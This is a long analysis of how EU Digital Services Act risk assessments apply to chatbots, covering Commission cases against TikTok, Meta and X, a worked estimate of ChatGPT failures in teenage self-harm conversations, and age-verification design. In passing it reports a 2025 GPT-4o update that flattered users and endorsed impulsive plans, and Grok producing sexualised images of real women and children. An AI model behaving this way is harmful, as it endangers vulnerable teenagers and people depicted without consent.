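In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could lead to compulsive use (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to the Commission, TikTok had disregarded indicators such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic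 Risk*, 2026).

The Commission made a similar case against Meta in July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night and about how its optimisation of reels and stories could lead to excessive use. In both investigations, the Commission read internal data and documents, reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission may therefore find an unfavourable internal study even if a company leaves it out of its assessment.

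These findings could still fail. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable. Article 34 does not mention addiction, and although Recital 83 helps the Commission by referring to interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, recitals are not binding. The Commission also has to show that the design contributes to compulsive use, and heavy use alone does not prove that.

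In November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The repetition causes the harm, even when each video complies with TikTok's rules.

TikTok had discussed this risk in its 2025 assessment, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. The assessment uses the term "Concentrated Content" for material that may become a problem when someone views it repeatedly. But TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also included long hours of use and social comparison. It rated the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk remaining after safeguards as medium. These ratings don't show how likely a 14-year-old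 is to be shown a harmful series of videos.

Isola also shows that TikTok's evidence for the medium rating did not measure the risk. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition applies to videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals does not show whether users still get video after video on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted its user controls, which does not show whether the controls helped.

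The most recent findings, dated 3 December, concern scam advertisements on Instagram and Facebook. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the severity and probability of the risk or examine the specific tactics that scammers repeatedly use. The Commission also objected that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments.

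In April, the Commission also provisionally found that Meta does not effectively enforce its own minimum age of 13, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*. This affects every figure about minors, because an assessment that sorts users by the age they declared will miss children who lied about their age.

| Case | Status in December 2026 | Similar fault in a chatbot assessment |
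|---|---|---|
| Temu, illegal products | Final | Citing studies of "AI and young people" without testing ChatGPT |
| AliExpress, illegal products | Final | Counting only how often a helpline number appeared |
| TikTok and Meta, addictive design | Provisional | Giving average daily use but leaving out use at night |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | Provisional | Checking single replies but never whole conversations |
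| Meta, scam advertisements | Provisional | Ignoring known ways around refusals, such as "it's for a friend" |

### From a feed to a chatbot

Article 34 covers recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", which plainly includes the model that writes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI would therefore gain little by arguing that the model is not a recommender system, even though much of the Commission's reasoning about TikTok and Meta concerns those systems. It could make that argument because the model writes its own replies, and because the DSA defines a recommender system as one that an online platform uses, while the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

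The word "dissemination" causes more difficulty. Article 34 refers to the dissemination of illegal content, and Hacker and colleagues read recital 80 as requiring some element of spread or amplification. If ChatGPT gives one teenager an unlawful answer, nobody else may see it, so OpenAI could argue that the content has not spread.

The better reading is that distribution should be judged across the whole service. Search engines also show results to one person at a time, and the legislature still applied this part of Article 34 to them. If a common request produces the same kind of unlawful answer for thousands of users, the service distributes it widely even though each user gets slightly different text. However, a search result leads to a page that others can see, while a chatbot's reply exists only in one conversation, so the point is open to argument in court.

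The dispute does not matter for most harms to teenagers, because the other three groups in Article 34 refer to "negative effects" and do not require anything to spread. A private conversation that worsens a teenager's mental health can therefore fall within the fourth group.

OpenAI would then have to examine which chatbot features could produce these effects. Memory can help a chatbot take into account that a user mentioned self-harm last week, but it can also make the chatbot seem like a friend who knows everything. A warm tone may make a teenager more likely to accept help or to keep talking late into the night. The assessment should compare the product with and without each feature, because a feature's effect on teenagers is hard to predict from its description.

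Engagement targets are harder to see from outside. A chatbot has no infinite scroll, but its developers may train it on users' ratings or choose the version that brings people back more often. Either practice can favour flattery, or replies that end with a question to keep the conversation going. If OpenAI's internal documents showed that it chose versions by return visits, and its assessment left this out, the omission would closely resemble what the Commission alleges against Meta.

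Advertisements give the provider a reason to want longer conversations. They can also exploit what a teenager has just said, such as when a diet product appears below a conversation about weight. OpenAI would have to examine such cases even if it shows no advertisements to users it believes to be minors, since some minors will have adult accounts.

### What other companies have written about generative AI and minors

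Several designated services already contain chatbots, so their risk assessments could have shown OpenAI how to do its own. In March 2024 the Commission asked eight services, among them Google Search, Bing, Instagram and Snapchat, how they had assessed the risks of generative AI, including those to minors and mental well-being. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that a year later most companies still rated AI as an emerging threat.

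The European Board for Digital Services reproduces passages from the 2025 assessments that suggest why the assessments are of limited use. Google considered the highest inherent risk to minors' rights to be that children below the minimum age would access its services and encounter harmful content or conduct. Instagram described the risk of people using the service to encourage self-harm or give instructions for it. This wording fits a harmful post by another user better than it fits a harmful answer to a teenager's question from the built-in Meta AI, which is the company's own product.

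The 2026 assessments go further, though unevenly. Scott and Jahangir report that Google added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Of the assessments they describe, Google's is the closest to what OpenAI will have to write. X acknowledged that AI features make intimate fakes cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as something people make elsewhere and post on X. The Commission, however, is investigating images made with X's own chatbot, Grok.

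TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026. The figure has the same weakness as its removal counts without an estimate of how many such videos it failed to label. Snapchat added two risks to minors: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not show whether users are safe.

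Civil society groups have been more direct about built-in AI. Save the Children Denmark told the European Board for Digital Services that platforms may be overlooking a systemic risk, because children now encounter AI tools by default, without looking for them. The Board lists chatbots' possible effects on minors' mental well-being as a concern. It also includes risks that companies have missed if several independent experts confirm them. The European Commission (2026) views the assessments favourably overall. In a reply to the European Parliament, it said they "clearly lead to improvements", but reserved the right to act against those that are not diligent.

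### A worked assessment of self-harm conversations at age 15

To assess the risk that ChatGPT fails a 15-year-old in a long conversation about self-harm, OpenAI would first have to define "long" and "fails." A long conversation could be one with more than 50 exchanges. ChatGPT fails if it gives information that makes self-harm easier, encourages secrecy, or does not guide the user towards help after a clear or indirect warning sign.

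In *Click, Branch, Audit*, Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) present a decision tree for assessing effects on fundamental rights under the DSA, which they refined in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts. Assessors using it divide a service into subsystems and consider how each could put someone in a vulnerable position, without treating any fixed group as always vulnerable. In this case, the person most at risk is a 15-year-old who talks to ChatGPT at night and has confided in nobody else. The subsystems to examine are the model, the memory function, the safety filters, the age estimate and the alerts to parents.

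The evidence should combine published tests, complaints and lawsuits with OpenAI's own records, because each source misses different things. Interviews with teenagers and clinicians can reveal what all of these sources leave out, such as why someone ignored a helpline number.

A first estimate of frequency can start from the rough figure of 18,000 teenagers in the EU who show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal intent each week. About 3,600 of them would be 15, if half of the EU's 4.8 million 15-year-olds use ChatGPT weekly. Both figures assume that 0.15% of weekly users show such signs, and the range below allows for a true rate three times lower or higher. OpenAI has not published how many of these conversations are long. The failure rates below run from about 13% to about half. Mock and colleagues found the lower rate in single conversations when the model had instructions for a teenage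 user, and the upper rate is close to their result for missing indirect signs of suicide risk.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users aged 15 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Share with explicit signs | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Share of those in long conversations | 10% | 60% |
| Share of long conversations in which ChatGPT fails | 13% | 50% |
| Users affected per week | about 16 | about 3,200 |

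The high estimate is 200 times the low one, and neither includes teenagers who injure themselves without suicidal intent. A researcher outside OpenAI could do little better. But OpenAI has evidence about its own service, so it would repeat Temu's first fault if it stopped at these estimates.

OpenAI could narrow the range by sampling, as in this example with invented numbers. Its detector flags 15,000 of the 2.4 million users in one week. Clinicians review 1,000 of the flagged users and confirm 200 cases, which suggests 3,000 real cases among all those flagged. They also review 10,000 users whom the detector did not flag and find two cases, which suggests about 480 missed cases. Because that estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,700. The estimated total is around 3,500. If 40% of these users had long conversations, that leaves 1,400. The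 clinicians grade 400 of these cases and find that ChatGPT failed in 60, or 15%. At that rate, about 210 users a week would be affected.

The sampling is a risk to fundamental rights, since strangers would be reading the private messages of thousands of children to find two missed cases. OpenAI could remove names, use software to screen the unflagged group first, and have clinicians read only the passages the software selects. This protects privacy better but may miss indirect signs, and OpenAI should explain its choice in the assessment.

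A weekly figure also doesn't show how many different people are affected over a year. If the same 3,600 teenagers showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly total would still be 3,600. If they were different teenagers each week, it would be about 187,000, or nearly 4% of all 15-year-olds in the EU. The same small group would need lasting help, while a new group each week would need safeguards that work on first contact. OpenAI can tell which case applies by following accounts over time.

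A risk assessment should report the probability of failure both for one user and for the whole service. With 210 ChatGPT failures a week among 2.4 million users, a given 15-year-old has a less than one in 10,000 chance of experiencing one in a given week. It is practically certain, however, that at least one user in the EU will experience one that week. A provider that reported only the first figure could call the risk remote.

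Sekwenz and colleagues judge severity by how serious the harm is, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A death is irreversible, so this risk belongs in the highest class even though it affects few users. The three kinds of failure still deserve separate ratings, because an average would hide that a reply that helps a teenager choose a method is worse than one that fails to suggest talking to a doctor.

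OpenAI can look for the design causes by running the same scripted conversations through different versions of ChatGPT, without exposing any teenager to them. For example, ChatGPT might fail in 6% of the conversations when the warning sign comes in the fifth exchange and in 18% when it comes in the sixtieth. If switching off memory lowered the second figure to 12%, memory would account for about half of the increase in long conversations. OpenAI would then have to look for other causes of the rest, such as a tendency to adopt the user's view as the conversation goes on. It should repeat the test with a more neutral tone and without questions at the end of replies.

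Some uncertainty would remain. Fifteen-year-olds with adult accounts are missing from the count. In Malta, which has about 5,000 people of that age, the same assumptions give only about four users a week with explicit signs. That is too few to measure failures, so OpenAI would have to rely on scripted tests in Maltese. OpenAI's records also cannot show whether a poor reply led to harm.

OpenAI should therefore list this risk separately, rate it at the highest severity, give the estimate of 210 users a week with its range, and name memory as a probable cause. It could repeat the same sampling a year later. If ChatGPT still failed in 15% of the long conversations, OpenAI would have to explain why its safeguards had made no difference, or face the objection that the Commission has raised against Meta.

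## Risk assessment before a new model or feature is launched

When OpenAI repeats its sampling after a year, ChatGPT will probably run on a different model. Article 34(1) of the DSA partly addresses such changes by requiring a risk assessment not only every year but also before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on systemic risks.

The provider has to finish the risk assessment before launching a new model or feature, and the Commission expects to receive the report before the launch, according to a 2024 announcement that CDE Almería reproduces. The provider does not need the Commission's permission to launch.

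The DSA defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact". OpenAI could argue that a new model behind the same chat window is not a functionality, because users can do the same things as before. The wording gives this argument some support, since the same paragraph elsewhere uses a broader term, the "functioning" of a service. But accepting this argument would exempt the change that affects ChatGPT's replies most from assessment, and the clause is meant to make providers look for harm before users encounter it.

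### Why a yearly cycle is too slow for a chatbot

A new chatbot model changes every reply at once. Social media companies also adjust their ranking systems constantly, but people still write most of the posts. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year.

The risk can change a lot between two versions of a model. In OpenAI's own tests on emotional reliance, for example, one update in 2025 nearly doubled GPT-5's score (higher is better). Within months, an assessment of the older version would have greatly overstated the risk. If an update instead made the model less safe, the earlier assessment would understate the risk.

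A chatbot's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed a software update that had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A yearly risk assessment could not have examined those instructions in time.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission first enforced the clause against TikTok. In April 2024, TikTok launched a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. According to SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite* (2024), they could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators.

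On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the app. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* reports that TikTok did not comply. Five days after the request, the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later.

In August 2024, TikTok committed to permanently withdrawing the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU and not launching another that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) announced that these commitments were binding, so breaking them would itself breach the DSA. The Commission closed the case after 105 days. In the Temu case, almost 19 months passed between the opening of proceedings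 and the fine, according to PPC Land's timeline.

The case was quick partly because the Commission could ask for a risk assessment that TikTok should already have had, without having to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted. It could do the same with a chatbot provider that launched a major feature without an assessment.

Two details are important for chatbots. TikTok had aimed the app at adults, but the Commission still cited minors, who may be more sensitive to addictive features. The launch also covered only two countries, so a provider cannot safely assume that a limited release falls outside the clause. The case ended with commitments from TikTok rather than a finding that it had broken the law, so the Commission never had to define "critical impact".

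### Grok on X

X has built Grok into its platform in stages since 2024. Grok has a public account there, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by replacing their clothes with bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

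The New York Times, the research organisation AI Forensics and CCDH, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues produced the New York Times estimate, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's results. Bouchaud (2026) analysed an earlier set of images for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

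| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January; two AI models sorted them and people checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January; AI-assisted sorting | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in total; 101 images of children, or about 23,000 in total |
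| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January; an AI model sorted them and a person checked some | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 30 images showed young women or girls in minimal clothing |

The figure for children is the least certain because it rests on 101 images. With sampling error alone, the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and classification errors would widen that range. Bouchaud found fewer such images, but most of that sample predates the surge. CCDH also counted swimwear as sexualised, so some images in its estimate may be legal. Even the lowest plausible figure amounts to thousands of images of children in less than two weeks.

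In most of the examples Bouchaud describes, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then told Grok to undress or degrade them. An assessment of only the risks to Grok's own teenage users would have missed people whose photographs someone else uploaded.

Around 8 January, X limited image generation on its platform to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible, according to Holyrood. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger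 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities on Grok.com.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission stated that the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening an investigation does not establish a breach.

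More than ten months later, the case was still undecided. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the outcome would affect the whole regime. If the Commission cannot enforce the DSA against sexual images of children, which are clearly illegal, Vergnolle sees little hope of enforcing it against more contested risks such as addictive design and disinformation.

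Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

Calling the X case "make-or-break" slightly overstates its importance, since the Commission has already fined Temu and AliExpress under the DSA's risk rules. But neither of those cases involved generative AI or a missing assessment before a launch. A decision against X would also leave open how to identify a conversation that slowly makes a 15-year-old more isolated, which is much harder than identifying an illegal image.

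For other chatbot providers, the most useful part of a decision would be the date on which X should have carried out the assessment. If the duty arose only when X first added Grok in 2024, later changes to a chatbot might fall outside the clause. If it arose again when X added image editing in December 2025, providers would have to assess each major extension of an existing chatbot. The second reading makes more sense, because assessing a chatbot that answers questions would reveal little about the risk that users will digitally undress their classmates with it.

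### Which changes are critical for teenagers

A reasonable test is whether a change could make a serious harm to teenagers noticeably more likely or expose many more teenagers to it. The size of a software change is a poor guide, since a few lines of instructions can affect these risks more than months of engineering.

| Kind of change | Probably critical | Probably not critical |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Replacing the model that most users get | Offering another model only to software developers |
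| New personality | A warmer, more agreeable tone for everyone | An optional setting for shorter answers |
| Longer memory | Drawing on all past conversations | Remembering a preferred language |
| Voice | First launch of spoken conversation | An additional accent |
| Image generation | Editing photographs of real people | Drawing clearer charts |
| Adult content | Allowing erotic role play | Using correct anatomical terms in health answers |
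| Advertising | Choosing advertisements from past conversations | Moving the "sponsored" label |

Replacing the default model should almost always require an assessment. Mock and colleagues found such large differences between models that the choice of model can matter more to a teenager than any visible feature. A provider cannot know that a new model is safer until it has tested it, though it will often expect it to be. Removing a model can also cause harm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days.

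OpenAI's update of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows that a change in a model's tone can become a safety problem. ChatGPT began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

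Such an update could plausibly have a critical impact on a teenager planning to run away. But the clause covers only functions "likely" to have a critical impact, and OpenAI did not expect one. If the provider's own expectation determined likelihood, a company with poor tests would have fewer duties than a company with good ones. The Commission should therefore judge likelihood by what a careful provider would have known, including from its testers' doubts.

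Memory and voice features can make a chatbot more useful and more like a friend. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o described testers who spoke to its voice mode as if they had formed a bond with it. This is weak evidence of lasting dependence, but enough to justify an assessment before a voice mode is first launched. Extending memory to all past conversations also deserves an assessment, because it could affect how a chatbot responds to a teenager who has confided in it for months.

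Grok showed that tools for editing photographs of real people have a critical impact on risk. The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people, but a provider would still have to assess other abusive edits. Erotic content is also critical, even if the provider restricts it to adults, because some teenagers have adult accounts. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for Grok in August 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, but it later postponed the launch.

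Advertising is the hardest case to judge. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT began showing advertisements to users of its free and cheapest paid versions in Europe in August 2026, selected at first by conversation topic, general location and device. The duty to assess risks before launch did not apply then, because the extra duties start only four months after designation, but the first yearly assessment must cover the advertisements. If ChatGPT later based advertisements on a user's history, it would probably need a separate assessment if they could reach teenagers, including those using adults' accounts.

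The risks from small changes can add up. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of test conversations about self-harm, and each of six updates raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points. No single update looks critical, but the rate ends at 19%. A provider should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one it fully assessed.

### Options for a clearer trigger

The simplest option is a fixed list of changes that always require an assessment, such as a new default model or the first launch of voice. Providers could plan around it, and the Commission could easily check compliance. But a list that named only new models would not have covered the April 2025 update, which OpenAI released as an improvement to an existing model. Listing every change to a model would cover that update, but would also require assessments of many harmless corrections.

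Waiting for a risk assessment before launching an update would also delay improvements. In the invented example of the yearly assessment, ChatGPT failed about 210 users aged 15 each week in long conversations about self-harm. If an update would halve that number, waiting four weeks for the assessment would lead to about 420 additional failures.

Alternatively, the Commission could require a full assessment whenever a chatbot's behaviour changes by more than a set amount on a standard test. Suppose the provider runs 2,000 scripted conversations with the old version and 2,000 with the new one, the old version fails in 10% of them, and a rise of two percentage points triggers an assessment. If the two versions are equally safe, chance will produce such a rise in slightly under 2% of comparisons. But a provider that tested 22 kinds of failure separately, the number Mock and colleagues used, would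 get at least one false alarm in about a third of updates, or about four unnecessary assessments a year if it updated the chatbot monthly.

Raising the trigger would reduce false alarms but miss more real deterioration. Even with the trigger at two points, the test would catch a true rise of two points only about half the time, although it would almost always catch a rise of four. Using more conversations would improve both results, and since software can run them overnight, most of the extra work would be checking the grading. A greater weakness is that a test finds only the problems its designers thought to include. OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy in April 2025, and a test of written replies would not have detected that Grok could undress people in photographs.

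Under a notice system, the provider would send the Commission a short description of each planned change, and the Commission would have perhaps ten working days to request a full assessment. This would work well for unusual features that no list anticipates. But every harmless update would wait two weeks, and if ten providers each sent 30 notices a year, Commission staff would have to read 300 a year. They would probably let most changes proceed with little scrutiny, and a provider could later defend itself by pointing out that the Commission had not requested an assessment.

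Combining these approaches would have fewer drawbacks than using any one alone. New abilities, such as voice or photo editing, would go on a short list of changes that always need a full assessment, because there is no earlier version to compare them with. Updates to existing abilities would go through the standard test and need a full assessment only if they failed. The provider would send notices for both without having to wait for a reply. Urgent fixes and rollbacks to an already assessed version should need only a notice afterwards. Otherwise, a provider in OpenAI's position in April 2025 would have to leave a harmful update running while it assessed the risks of removing it.

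## Measures to protect teenagers and whether they work

Article 35 requires a provider to reduce the risks it identifies, whether in its yearly assessment or before a launch. The measures must be reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risk, and the provider must pay particular attention to their impact on fundamental rights. OpenAI already runs many of the safeguards it could cite to meet this duty.

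Article 35, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lists eleven kinds of measure. One covers targeted measures for the rights of the child, such as age verification, parental controls, and tools that help minors report abuse or get support. Others are just as relevant to a chatbot, including changes to the design of the service, tests of its algorithms, limits on advertising and stronger internal supervision. The provider "may" use these measures "where applicable", so it can choose among them. OpenAI could decide against age verification if it showed that something else reduced the risk equally well.

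The DSA does not define "effective". After a public consultation, the Commission can issue guidelines on applying Article 35 to a specific risk, as it did in 2024 for elections. But its most detailed advice on minors concerns Article 28.

### The Commission's guidelines for platforms

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), a platform that minors can use should review its risks to them at least once a year, make their accounts private by default, turn off autoplay and notifications, and stop using features designed mainly to keep them online. The Commission also wants platforms to act on reasonable signs that a feature puts children at risk, without waiting for proof of harm.

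Several paragraphs deal with chatbots built into platforms:

- The platform should assess a chatbot's risks to minors before offering it to them.
- The chatbot should not switch itself on, and minors and their parents should be able to opt out easily.
- It should not appear among a minor's friends or suggested contacts.
- A warning that the chatbot is not human and can be wrong should stay within reach throughout the conversation.
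- The chatbot should not steer minors towards purchases.
- Filters should detect and block harmful prompts.

Snapchat's My AI seems hard to reconcile with the second point because it is built into the app. But advice to keep a chatbot out of sight makes little sense for ChatGPT, because the chatbot is the product. The paragraphs on AI contain nothing specific about flattery, romantic role play or memory.

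For a search engine, the guidelines are at most persuasive. The Commission has committed to using them as a benchmark when it applies Article 28, which covers only platforms, and even a platform that adopts every measure cannot assume that it complies. The Commission also states that the guidelines do not interpret the duties of very large services, which may have to do more. However, it invites very large platforms and search engines to include the recommended review in their Article 34 assessments, so it evidently expects both to read the guidelines. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that custom GPTs make ChatGPT partly a platform, the guidelines apply directly to that part.

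OpenAI would be wise to use the Commission's recommended safeguards as a checklist and explain any it does not follow. The Commission could ask why a safeguard it recommends for Instagram is missing from ChatGPT, though it could hardly object to a chatbot being prominent on its own website.

### Finding out who is a minor

Most safeguards for teenagers work only if the service knows which users are teenagers. The Commission distinguishes between self-declaration, where users state their age, estimation, which gives a probable age, and verification, which relies on identity documents or similar proof. It rejects self-declaration as too easy to get around. It judges other methods by how accurate they are, how reliably they work in everyday conditions, how easily minors can evade them, how far they intrude on users' rights, and whether they disadvantage particular groups.

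ChatGPT combines all three methods. Users state their age when they register, and a model then estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. The signals include the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If an account appears to belong to a minor, OpenAI moves it to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. An adult moved there by mistake can switch back by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

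OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) to extend its age prediction system to the EU within weeks. By November, its help page had a special rule for Italy, where Persona may require both a selfie and a document, so the system was evidently running in at least part of the EU.

OpenAI describes how the system works on both pages but gives no error rates, although the Commission's guidelines ask platforms that restrict access by age to publish them. The rates matter because minors are a small share of ChatGPT's users, so even a low error rate for adults can put more adults than minors in the teenage version. For example, a chatbot might have 100 million users, 10% of them minors, and a classifier that mistakes 10% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors. It would leave 1 million minors in the adult version and put 4.5 million adults in the teenage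 version with 9 million minors, so a third of the teenage version's users would be adults. If only 1% of the chatbot's users were minors, the same classifier would make that share about 85%.

The provider can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, or it can ask people for proof. The table compares four designs, again with invented figures.

| Design | Minors in the adult version | Adults in the teenage version | Adults who prove their age |
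|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone, as above | 1 million | 4.5 million | None |
| Stricter prediction, which misses 2% of minors and misjudges 20% of adults | 200,000 | 18 million | None |
| The first prediction, then 80% of misjudged adults prove their age and 5% of detected minors cheat | 1.45 million | 900,000 | 3.6 million |
| Teenage version for everyone without proof; 70% of adults provide it and 2% of minors cheat | 200,000 | 27 million | 63 million |

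OpenAI's system most resembles the third design, in which adults misclassified as minors can appeal, but minors can use the same appeal to get around the restrictions. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* reported that OpenAI meant the classifier both to protect minors and to make an adult mode possible. The best design depends on what the adult version contains. Misclassifying a million minors as adults would be a much more serious failure if that version offered erotica.

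Errors are also most common around the 18th birthday. If a method's estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of two years, it would mistake someone aged 17 and a half for an adult 40% of the time, but someone aged 14 and a half only 4% of the time. A method can therefore miss few minors on average but many 17-year-olds, who in the French survey were more likely than younger teenagers to bring intimate matters to a chatbot. The Commission's guidelines give, as an example of what not to do, a hypothetical platform that enforces a minimum age of 13 with a margin of error of two years.

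The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts stayed in the adult version after testers said they were 13, which is some evidence that OpenAI's system fails to protect teenagers. The accounts were new and the testers were not real teenagers, so the result is little evidence of the overall miss rate. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the system defaults to the safer version when it has incomplete information. A direct statement of age is also the easiest signal to act on, and ignoring it is hard to defend even if some adults claim to be 13 as a joke.

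Behavioural prediction may also treat some adults unfairly. An adult who attends evening school, or who writes simple sentences in a second language, may be judged younger than a colleague of the same age. The provider would have to compare error rates between such groups to check for this.

Verification is more accurate, and the EU is developing a method that doesn't require users to hand over an identity document each time. Euronews reported in April 2026 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced an age verification app. The app stores proof that the user is 18 or older and shares only that fact. It does not reveal the user's identity to the website, or show the organisation that issued the proof where the person uses it. Member states must also offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which will be able to confirm a user's age in a similar way.

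ChatGPT's own age check may give OpenAI the user's date of birth, while the Commission wants platforms to store no more than an age group. Persona deletes the selfie or document used for the check within seven days and does not pass it on. OpenAI's help page does not list the EU app among the accepted proofs. A proof of being over 18 also cannot distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old, so the app can do this only in countries that issue proofs for younger ages.

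The European Commission considers age verification appropriate for pornography, gambling and services whose own terms require users to be 18. The same advice would apply to a companion chatbot that is a platform and admits only adults. In a reply to the European Parliament, the Commission cited its proceedings against four pornography sites, which concern, among other things, the lack of effective age verification. For services with medium risks, the Commission accepts age estimation if an independent third party provides it or independent experts have audited it.

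### What changes once the service knows

**Separate rules for under-18s.** A provider can give the model extra instructions for teenage accounts, train it to follow a separate policy, or apply stricter filters. ChatGPT for Teens reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also shows no advertisements.

In Mock and colleagues' tests, giving the models instructions for a teenage user reduced failures on substance use but did not help them detect indirect signs of suicide risk. The benefit also depends on how many minors the age check detects. If a service detected 90% of minors and failed in 22% of substance use scenarios with the instructions and 56% without them, the average failure rate for all minors would be about 25%.

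Some protections should apply to every account. Adults also need chatbots that detect signs of suicide risk, and a provider that improved detection for everyone would not need to know anyone's age. The Commission encourages platforms to extend its recommended measures to all users for much the same reason.

**Limits on romantic role play.** ChatGPT for Teens restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended conversations for minors, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version. In Mock and colleagues' tests, romantic and sexual failures fell sharply when the models had instructions for a teenage user. The rule is relatively easy to write because the model can detect the behaviour from the conversation, but it still has to let a 16-year-old write a love scene for a school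 play.

Emotional dependence is harder to write a rule about, since a chatbot can encourage it without any romance. The Commission proposed a law on 17 September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, that would make providers avoid designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could then no longer act as minors' "human friends". The proposal covers general chatbots as well as companions, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

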